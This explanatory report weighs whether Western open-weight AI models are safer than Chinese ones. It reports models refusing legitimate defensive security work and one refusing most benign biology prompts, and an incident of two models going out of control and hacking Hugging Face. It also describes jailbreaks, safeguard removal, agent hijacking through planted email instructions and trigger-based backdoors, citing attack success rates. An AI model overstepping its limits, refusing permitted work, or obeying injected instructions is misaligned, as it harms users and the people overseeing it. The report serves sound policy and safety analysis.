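# Whether Western open-weight AI models are safer than Chinese ones

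## What are open-weight models, and who releases them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify, given enough computing power. The most capable open-weight models of late 2026 come from Chinese companies. American and European companies also release open-weight models, and some people want them to release more because they think a Western model would be safer than the Chinese one a user would otherwise pick. That claim combines several others, which are easier to separate once it is clear what a developer shares when it releases weights and what it keeps.

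### What a download contains

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers and a procedure for combining them with the text a user types in. Training adjusts the numbers until the network's output is useful. The numbers then stay fixed, and these final values are the model's weights. According to the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, the weights determine how the model interprets its input and generates its output. "Parameters" means nearly the same thing, and developers state a model's size as its number of parameters.

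Anyone with the model file and suitable hardware can run the model without an account or a connection to the developer. This is called self-hosting, and its difficulty depends mostly on the model's size. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes its newest release as "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters. Running it takes far more hardware than most people own.

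The holder of the weights can also fine-tune them, that is, train the model further on examples of their own choosing, which changes the numbers. Reflection AI, an American startup, published fine-tuning recipes alongside its model Beam. It added tools for measuring how a customisation alters the model's capabilities and its safety guardrails, as Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, reported. Such tools have a use even for well-meaning customers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data wore down a model's safety training without anyone intending it. (The framework is joint work between Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so it does not come from people hostile to releasing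 weights.)

Finally, the holder can copy the file and pass it on, modified or not. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. For the same reason, a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it, whereas a company that hosts its own model can update it for every user at once.

An open-weight release provides less than "open source" requires, although journalists and companies often use the two terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative also asks for the training code and the training data, or at least a full account of the data where the law prevents sharing it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the required information about data. Fully open models do exist. In the lecture *Open Language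 Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped to build one, lists OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall somewhere in between, since Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all of it. Lambert puts Meta's models in the same weights-only class as those of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Outsiders can test how any model in this class behaves but cannot look up what it was trained on, whether its developer is Western or Chinese.

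Aside from custom terms, which some Chinese and Western developers use, both groups also release models under standard permissive licences. DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 carry the MIT licence, while Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss carry Apache 2.0. Both licences let people use, change and sell the model freely. Under the custom terms for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to sell access to the model. Meta also attaches an acceptable-use policy, which may give it a legal claim against a violator it can identify but does not stop the software from running. Lambert notes that much of this licensing has never come before a court.

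### Safeguards that travel and safeguards that stay behind

When somebody uses a closed model such as Claude or GPT, several safeguards can limit misuse. The company may filter the incoming text, and the model may refuse a harmful request because its developer trained it to. A second filter may check the output. The company can also keep logs, look for patterns of abuse and ban the account.

Downloading an open-weight model includes its model-level safeguards, which are the refusals and other cautious behaviour that the developer trained into it. The download doesn't include system-level safeguards, such as the filters, monitoring and account bans that a host runs around the model. Anyone who self-hosts can add their own filters, but nobody can make them do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people can trivially disable external safeguards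 on an open-weight model and can tamper with the model itself in any way they like. The original developer will usually not find out. According to Tse and colleagues, the developer can no longer observe how people use the model, detect abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should set lower danger thresholds than developers of closed models, who have other defences.

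Model-level safeguards can fail through jailbreaks or safeguard removal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, without changing the weights. Safeguard removal changes the weights so that the model stops refusing at all. Jailbreaks can work on both closed and open models, but safeguard removal in this sense requires the weights. Once one person has done it, everyone else can download the result.

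If a tester compares an American closed model, running behind its company's filters, with a downloaded Chinese model, the result mixes the effect of nationality with the effect of openness. It cannot show that the American model would still be safer if its developer released the weights. Testing that requires comparing open models from both countries.

### Three ways to use a Chinese model

People who worry about "using DeepSeek" or "using Kimi" may have any of three arrangements in mind, and the risks differ a good deal.

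One way to use a model is through the developer's own app or programming interface. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro this way on October 23, 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) tried it on launch day through Moonshot's interface, then the normal route for developers. With this kind of access, the Chinese company receives the user's prompts and decides which filters apply.

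A Western cloud company can also host a model once its weights are public, by loading them onto its own servers and selling access. Prompts then go to the host, which chooses the system-level safeguards, and the original developer need not see any of the traffic. The $20 million clause in Kimi K3's licence suggests that Moonshot expects other companies to run such services.

The remaining option is to run the model on one's own machines, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls independent deployment. This became possible in early November, when Moonshot's weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Users who run the model themselves don't have to share their prompts with an outside company, but they also don't get filters from one.

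The objection that a Chinese app sends its users' data to a Chinese company applies to the app. It doesn't apply to the same model on a server in Ohio, unless the software around the model leaks data in some other way. But the model's refusals, any political slant, its susceptibility to attack, and any behaviour that someone has hidden in it are all in the weights, so they are present wherever the model runs.

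### Who releases what

In this report, a Western open model is an open-weight model from a developer based in North America or Europe, and a Chinese open model is one from a developer based in mainland China. The training data, and any earlier models the developer built on, may come from elsewhere.

At first, open-weight models came mostly from Western companies. In Lambert's timeline of key releases, every 2023 entry is from Meta or the French company Mistral. From the start of 2025 to August 2026, every entry is Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss. Meta, for years the main Western supplier, kept its first Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. It changed course in August, when it released Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of a larger model, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

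Several Western releases followed in the autumn. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Meta's Muse Spark Open came out on October 15 with 816 billion parameters, and Reflection's Beam a day later with 501 billion. Meta called its model the most capable American open-weight model to date. That was no longer true by December 1, when Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and outscored Muse Spark Open on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon published. Inkling 2 Small, from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, also beat Meta's model on all seven.

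| Developer | Based in | Current open-weight models | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | V4 family, including V4.1 Flash | MIT licence |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 dates from June 2026, GLM-5.3 from late summer |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | July and November 2026; K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 family | 27-billion-parameter version from August 2026 |
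| Amazon | US | Ergo | December 2026; 1.1 trillion parameters |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer | October and August 2026; 816 and 30 billion parameters |
| Reflection AI | US | Beam | October 2026; 501 billion parameters; Apache 2.0 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | US | Inkling, Inkling 2 Small | From a startup |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nemotron releases include much of the training data |
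| Google | US | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0; earlier Gemma licences restricted use |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss | August 2025; Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Among the open models Amazon tested against Ergo |

Chinese open models still lead American ones, but by less than before. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored models on a common index on December 3 and measured how long before that date a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model overall, and 177 days for Ergo, the best American one, a difference of about three months. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Amazon reports 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2% for Ergo, 56.6% for Muse Spark Open and 42.0% for Beam. Amazon ran these tests itself and had a product to sell, though its results put a Chinese competitor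 first. Chinese models also take most of the places among the most popular open models on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

New models overtake older ones so quickly that a safety test from the summer of 2026 covers neither of the two current leaders. Any finding in this report about "Chinese models" or "Western models" therefore describes only the models the testers had at the time.

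### What "safer" can mean

The most familiar sense of safety concerns misuse by the operator, the person running the model. An operator might want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which would put third parties at risk. Researchers usually measure this by the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. But the danger also depends on how capable the model is. A weak model that answers everything may be less dangerous than a strong one that usually refuses, particularly if the operator can remove the refusals. Developers can also try to limit a model's harmful abilities. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

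A company that deploys a model for ordinary work faces a different risk, called agent hijacking, in which an outsider gets the company's AI agent to work against its own user. For instance, a stranger might send an email with instructions buried in it for the agent that sorts the company's inbox. The company has every reason to keep the model's safeguards and add more, so the ease of removing them matters much less than it does for misuse.

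Honesty on political subjects is separate from resistance to hijacking. A model that resists every hijacking attempt may still decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or may present the Chinese government's account of it as fact, and the person it misleads may never notice.

A model can also have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately added and that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. A compliance rate doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, because a model with one can behave well on every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

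Lastly, accountability depends on the developer rather than the model's weights. It covers what a company discloses about its testing, which laws and promises bind it, and whether anyone can hold it responsible for harm. A new law can change how accountable a model's developer is even if the weights stay the same.

No single ranking can cover all of these, even with complete data. A compliance rate is a percentage, the presence of a backdoor is a yes-or-no fact that testers may be unable to establish, and legal accountability is not a quantity. To produce an overall score, somebody would have to decide how much resistance to hijacking makes up for a given suspicion of a backdoor. A bank that runs a model on its own servers and an official trying to prevent bioterrorism would reasonably weigh these very differently. The answers also depend on how the model is deployed. The same Kimi weights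 expose a user's data to Moonshot in one setting and not in another, and an operator can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

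## Why might a Western release make the world safer?

The safety case for releasing Western weights is an argument about substitution. If a Western model is free to download, some people who would have used a Chinese one will use it instead, and if it does less harm in their hands, total harm may fall, even though the release also puts another powerful model beyond anyone's control. The argument rests on four premises:

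1. Capable open-weight models will exist whatever Western companies do.
2. The best of them are Chinese.
3. Chinese open models are less safe, more censored or less trustworthy than the ones Western companies would release.
4. A Western release would take users away from Chinese models.

A Western release attracts people who would not have used a Chinese model at all, as well as people who would have, so proponents' conclusion that it reduces harm doesn't quite follow.

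### How secure the premises are

Nobody can recall the open-weight models that are already out, and they are capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

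Future Chinese releases are less certain, since they depend partly on Beijing. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as settled policy. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, pointed out in Tech Policy Press that Xi's speech also called for "security and controllability". Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leaders of Chinese labs reported no pressure to close their models, although news reports indicated that the government was considering export restrictions on advanced ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai announced a two-week delay to GLM-5.3's weights for safety work, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But if Beijing stopped such releases, a Western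 developer that kept publishing weights could eventually be giving away capabilities that nobody else was.

Few people dispute that the best open models are Chinese. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) described them as having caught up or even pulled ahead by December 2025, and they still led a year later. This complicates the argument for a Western release, because users have little reason to switch to a much weaker Western model. The releases most likely to displace Chinese models are therefore also the ones that could do the most damage if misused.

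The claim that Chinese models are less safe combines several claims, any of which could be true without the others. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites US government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, stresses that Chinese developers are subject to a National Intelligence Law that can oblige them to help the state collect intelligence. The policy researcher Tim Fist warned Congress in April 2025 that AI agents built on DeepSeek could contain a backdoor, perhaps one triggered when the model detects that it is running inside an American organisation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, found large disparities in safety practice between developers as well as between jurisdictions, so a country's average may be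 a poor guide to any one model.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that closed American models cannot draw users away from Chinese models alone. Open models are often cheaper, and many businesses and researchers want to modify a model or keep their data on their own systems. This is a good reason to think only an open model could compete for those users. How many would switch is an empirical question, and a Western release might draw many of its users from closed models instead.

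### Who makes the argument

Jared Dunnmon made an early version of the case in a January 2025 paper. By July the US government had adopted the goal of leading in open models, mainly to gain influence. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and describes them as geostrategically valuable because they could become global standards in business and research. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) inferred that Washington wanted other countries to choose American models over Chinese ones. The plan also directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Its passage on open models does not claim that an American release would be harder to misuse, and it leaves the release decision to the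 developer.

OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later and gave both political and safety reasons. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) described the models as a form of soft power and an incentive for "swing states" to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke of an American stack "based on democratic values", according to Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025).

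OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives the safety reasons for the release. OpenAI filtered out some harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear data before training. Then, as an attacker might, it fine-tuned versions of the model on specialised biology and cybersecurity data so that they no longer refused. Those versions did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as high capability, and the company says this informed its decision to release. The result is evidence that the release would add little danger. It is not evidence about whether anyone would give up a Chinese model, and OpenAI could have used it to justify the release even if no Chinese models existed.

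By July 2026 OpenAI's position was less clear. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could be "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. In the same month OpenAI joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and many others in signing an industry letter in favour of open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), as the letter is titled, acknowledges that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in models they can inspect. Both are arguments for openness in general, so they apply as much to Chinese models such as Kimi as to OpenAI's gpt-oss.

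Hedlin gives a fuller safety argument, with two benefits that don't depend on users switching. One is that American labs could spread better safeguards. Hedlin expects the US to be better placed to develop ways of removing dangerous capabilities and building guardrails that users cannot easily strip out, because it has the research talent and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. New releases would spread these methods worldwide, and the US could share them with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This argument depends on such methods working. It is also a clearer case for publishing the methods than for releasing powerful weights, since a lab could demonstrate a safeguard on a small model.

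The other benefit is diplomatic. If the US and China both have frontier open-weight models, a safety agreement would impose comparable obligations on each. Hedlin thinks that if only China has them, a US proposal to regulate them would look like a pretext for holding back a competitor. That seems plausible, although a larger American open-weight industry would also have more to lose from strict limits and might lobby against them.

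In the Manhattan Institute's version, American labs would release capable open models on a predictable schedule, but only after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

### The case against

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server rather than on who made the model, according to Semafor. This is right about data privacy, and a company that hosts Kimi itself doesn't need an American model to protect its data. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, says that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. If a careful operator can provide most of the protection, switching to a Western model improves safety less. Hosting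 can limit the damage that a hijacked or backdoored agent does, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

Henry Papadatos, of the safety non-profit SaferAI, objects to releasing dangerous capabilities at all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts his view with that of Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

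Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, shares the doubt about defence in *Our position on open-weights models*. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to roll out. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, opposes a ban on open ones and wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also favours testing models for safety regardless of origin. Amodei adds that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. This also weakens the displacement argument, because persuading those businesses to switch voluntarily wouldn't affect attackers either.

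Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagrees with Papadatos. He told Hall that once comparable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep such capabilities from malicious actors. The disagreement depends largely on how capable the proposed release is. If it is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro at every dangerous task, Stoica's point is hard to dispute. If an American lab released its strongest closed model, it would provide abilities that no open model yet offers, so it would be false that malicious actors could get them anyway.

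Some American practitioners go further and say that Chinese open models already help safety. Sina News' *美国AI业界人士：中国开放模型更有利于维护AI安全* (2026), summarising a South China Morning Post report from August, quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, as saying that open-weight models seem safer than closed ones. When Ng and a colleague wanted to check the security of an AI agent they had released, advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to help, so they used two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

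In July 2026, two OpenAI models went out of control and hacked into Hugging Face. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open model helped with the defence. Hall reports that commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

These cases compare open models with closed ones, so they don't show that Chinese open models are safer than Western open models. A Western open model that would analyse malicious code might have worked just as well. The cases do show that a model's refusals can hinder defenders. GLM-5.2 was useful to them because it would handle attack code, which is behaviour that looks bad in a misuse test. Gardels reports in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that Ng is also concerned about Chinese open models spreading worldwide while most American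 ones stay closed.

### When a release reduces harm

Simple algebra shows how much safer a Western model would have to be. Let D be the amount of use that moves from Chinese models to the Western one, and A the amount of new use. Let hC be the expected harm per unit of use of a Chinese model, and hW the same for the Western model.

Without the release, the use that would have moved causes D·hC of harm, and the new use causes none because it doesn't happen. With the release, all of this use runs on the Western model and causes (A + D)·hW. The difference is:

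change in harm = (A + D)·hW − D·hC = A·hW − D·(hC − hW)

A·hW is the harm from new use, and D·(hC − hW) is the harm that switching avoids. The release helps only if the second is larger. When hC is positive, that condition is the same as:

hW / hC < D / (A + D)

The right-hand side is the share of the Western model's use that came from Chinese models. If that share is 80%, the Western model must cause less than 80% as much harm per unit of use as the Chinese models for the release to reduce total harm, and if it is 20%, less than 20% as much. A Western model can therefore be safer than the Chinese models and still increase total harm. If they are equally harmful, any new use increases total harm.

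The formula leaves some things out. People who switch from a closed model are neither displaced from a Chinese one nor wholly new, and they may no longer be subject to a host's filters and monitoring. Their contribution is hW minus the harm they caused before. If Chinese developers adopt American safeguards, as Hedlin hopes, the effect on people who never switch needs a separate term. Defensive work such as Hugging Face's can have negative expected harm, and then the full expression is needed because the ratio no longer applies. The formula also counts only harm, so a release that fails the test might still be worth making for its other benefits.

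### Honest, careless and malicious users

The test needs separate values for different kinds of user, because they choose models for different reasons and cause harm in different ways.

Honest users, such as a firm automating its invoices, keep a model's safeguards and may add their own. The main risks they face are hijacking, slanted answers and hidden behaviour in the weights. If Western models are better in these respects, honest users who switch to them benefit and have no motive to undo the improvement.

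Careless users don't intend harm, but they might run a model without filters, give an agent access to too many files, or weaken the model's safety training by fine-tuning it. The model's default behaviour matters a great deal for these users, but any safety advantage a Western model has helps only to the extent that it survives what they do to the model.

CAISI notes that malicious users can get around either model's refusals, however robust. The harm they do then depends mostly on how useful the model is for the attack. An attacker has little reason to switch to a Western model unless it is more useful, in which case the switch adds harm. If it is less useful, the attacker stays with the Chinese model and the harm is unchanged. A Western release could reduce harm from malicious users mainly if unskilled attackers choose the most familiar model and give up when it refuses.

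Averaging over all three groups can give the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest users account for 900 units of displaced use and 100 units of new use, and that harm per unit falls from 1 to 0.5. Their total harm drops by 400. Now suppose that one unit of malicious use also moves to the Western model because it is slightly better at hacking, and that the expected harm from that unit rises from 5,000 to 5,500. Total harm across all users then rises by 100. An analyst who took D and A from download counts and the harm ratio from ordinary users would compare 0.5 with 0.9 and wrongly conclude that the release made the world safer.

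## Do Western open models refuse harmful requests more reliably?

American closed models usually refuse harmful requests more reliably than Chinese open models, but it is less clear that Western open models do. Few tests compare open models with each other, and those that do find larger differences between developers than between countries. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss resists attacks better than DeepSeek's models, but models from Mistral and Meta have done worse under attack than every Chinese model in the same test.

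Testers measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, both with and without jailbreaks. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both measures, so a good test also includes harmless requests. Models often do well on one measure and badly on another, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between studies.

### The US government's tests of Chinese models

DeepSeek's reputation for weak safeguards goes back to its R1 model. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them, Fortune (2025) reported.

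CAISI published a broader comparison that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models.

Of the four American models in that evaluation, only gpt-oss was open. The others, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4, were closed, so a DeepSeek user could not have downloaded them instead. NIST's summary gives no separate figure for gpt-oss, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied 5 to 12% of the time. If CAISI's jailbreak test included gpt-oss, as the wider evaluation did, then gpt-oss complied at most 12% of the time, and the gap between an American open model and a Chinese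 one was more than 80 percentage points.

MeriTalk noted that CAISI acknowledged "methodological limitations" in its measurements. CAISI's announcement was also openly political, quoting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, it is hard to attribute a gap that large to presentation.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek had, though not in every respect. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the model's refusals in three ways, using a downloaded copy run on CAISI's own servers.

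The first test used 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one against each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and when it answered, the jailbreak often made the answer less detailed.

Next, CAISI gave the model 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which an AI agent tries to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working exploit. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each attempt could run to 300 messages. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of refusing none of the ten (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). But the result rules out refusal anywhere near as reliable as GLM-5.2's on the first test.

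The third test used sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI concludes from the two cyber results that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with hacking when the request isn't overtly malicious. This is a serious weakness because attackers don't have to state a criminal purpose. It is also hard to fix without hindering defenders, who build exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous.

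According to The Next Web, SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. Britain's AISI said its tests of recent open models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards", though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

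A model's refusal rate on direct requests can also reveal little about how well its safeguards withstand attacks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, but their attacks on its safeguards succeeded 98 to 100% of the time.

### Filters on one side only

Most of these comparisons put a Chinese open model against an American closed one without giving both the same safeguards. In the refusal tests for its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus through their developers' cloud services with system-level safeguards on, including specialised filters where the developer had set them up. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without adding filters.

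CAISI sensibly wanted to test each model as people would encounter it. That is the right comparison for a company choosing between Claude and a self-hosted GLM-5.2, but not for predicting how Claude would behave if Anthropic released its weights.

A host's filter could greatly distort the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American model answers 50% of harmful requests without a filter, and that its host's filter blocks 80% of those answers. A tester who measures the two together would find a compliance rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. If a Chinese model without a filter answers 40%, the American model looks four times as safe. But when someone runs the American model's public weights without the filter, it is less safe than the Chinese model.

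CAISI's capability tests suggest that the filters matter a lot for hacking. To measure how well each model could build exploits, CAISI used versions of the American models with system-level safeguards disabled "to reduce refusals", but with model-level safeguards still on. Opus 4.8 reached 38.1% of the available milestones on the full ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. These are not compliance rates, because CAISI didn't report how often the American models refused. But the models' safety training clearly did not prevent them from doing a great deal of exploit development. If OpenAI or Anthropic released these weights, users would get that behaviour without the filters that now restrict it.

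The same problem affects other comparisons. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 64 to 100% of the time, but never worked on "safeguarded Claude models". Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to work on safety, and the result reflects badly on that work. But the paper comes from Anthropic, a competitor, and it doesn't show how Claude's weights would do without external safeguards. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 is similarly ambiguous because a refusal from a hosted model may come from the model or from a filter around it.

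The results also depend on which American models are tested. Both of CAISI's comparisons used only OpenAI and Anthropic models, which are among the hardest American models to jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) summarises a test of 15 closed models from five American companies, which Cisco published in May 2026. Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 11.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and 73.4% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the rate was 88.3% with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on.

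American models therefore span almost the whole range from robust to very weak. The newest American open models come from neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to refuse as reliably as Claude does.

### Eight open models in one test

The best direct comparison of open models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco, 2025), is a year old. It reports attacks on eight open-weight models from Chinese, American and French developers.

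Cisco's researchers first sent each model 1,024 separate prompts drawn at random from the company's own collection. Another AI model then held conversations with each target, usually five to ten turns long, in pursuit of 96 harmful goals, and could adapt to the target's replies. The figures below are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Developer | Based in | Single prompt | Conversation |
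|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | France | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | US | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | China | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | China | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | China | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | US | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | Google | US | 15.33% | 25.86% |

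On average, single-prompt attacks succeeded about equally often against the two groups, at 12.7% for the Chinese models and 13.3% for the Western ones. Attacks sustained over a conversation succeeded more often against the Chinese models, at 71.4% compared with 59.9%. Western models had both the two best and the two worst individual results in these longer attacks.

Most of that second gap comes from Gemma. Without it, the Western average rises to 68.4%, three points below the Chinese one. The version Cisco tested has only one billion parameters, compared with Llama's 70 billion. Such a small model may lose track of a long conversation or fail to produce what the attacker wants, so its low score could partly reflect a lack of ability. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on alignment, but they did not test a larger Gemma, and they list comparing different sizes of the same model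 as future work.

The three Chinese models and five Western ones form 15 possible pairs. The Western model was harder to break in conversation in 8 of them and easier in the other 7. Switching from DeepSeek V3.1 to gpt-oss-20b would have halved the attack success rate, while switching from GLM-4.5-Air to Llama would have raised it from 48% to 87%.

Chang and colleagues think developers' priorities explain the pattern. In their view, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba concentrated on capability and left customers to add guardrails, whereas Google and OpenAI did more safety work before release. Cisco inferred this from what the companies wrote about their models and didn't test it by experiment. But grouping the developers by priorities fits the numbers better than grouping them by nationality.

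The study has weaknesses besides the small size of its Gemma model. Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both to conduct the conversations and to judge whether the attacks succeeded, and it warns that its results may include false positives and negatives. Cisco also sells products that protect AI models from such attacks, so it has an interest in finding that every model needs protection, but no similar interest in whether Chinese or Western models do better. The models also differ in age. Mistral Large-2 came out in July 2024, more than a year before DeepSeek V3.1.

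Success rates from different studies cannot be combined into one ranking. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, including V3.1, with a jailbreak. R1-0528, which CAISI called the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of harmful requests, so V3.1 presumably complied at least that often. Cisco's single-prompt attacks succeeded against V3.1 only 18% of the time. CAISI had picked a jailbreak that worked, while Cisco averaged over a large random sample that included many that didn't. The studies agree better on gpt-oss, which was among the most robust open models in Cisco's test. CAISI's range for American models is consistent with that result.

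### When Chinese models refuse more

Some tests find that some Chinese models refuse far more than Western ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models biology research prompts at three levels of risk: benign, borderline and dual-use (useful for both legitimate research and harm). Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 94.6% of them, the most of any model. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused the least, at 0.1%, and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.4%. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and V3.2, also refused almost nothing at any level.

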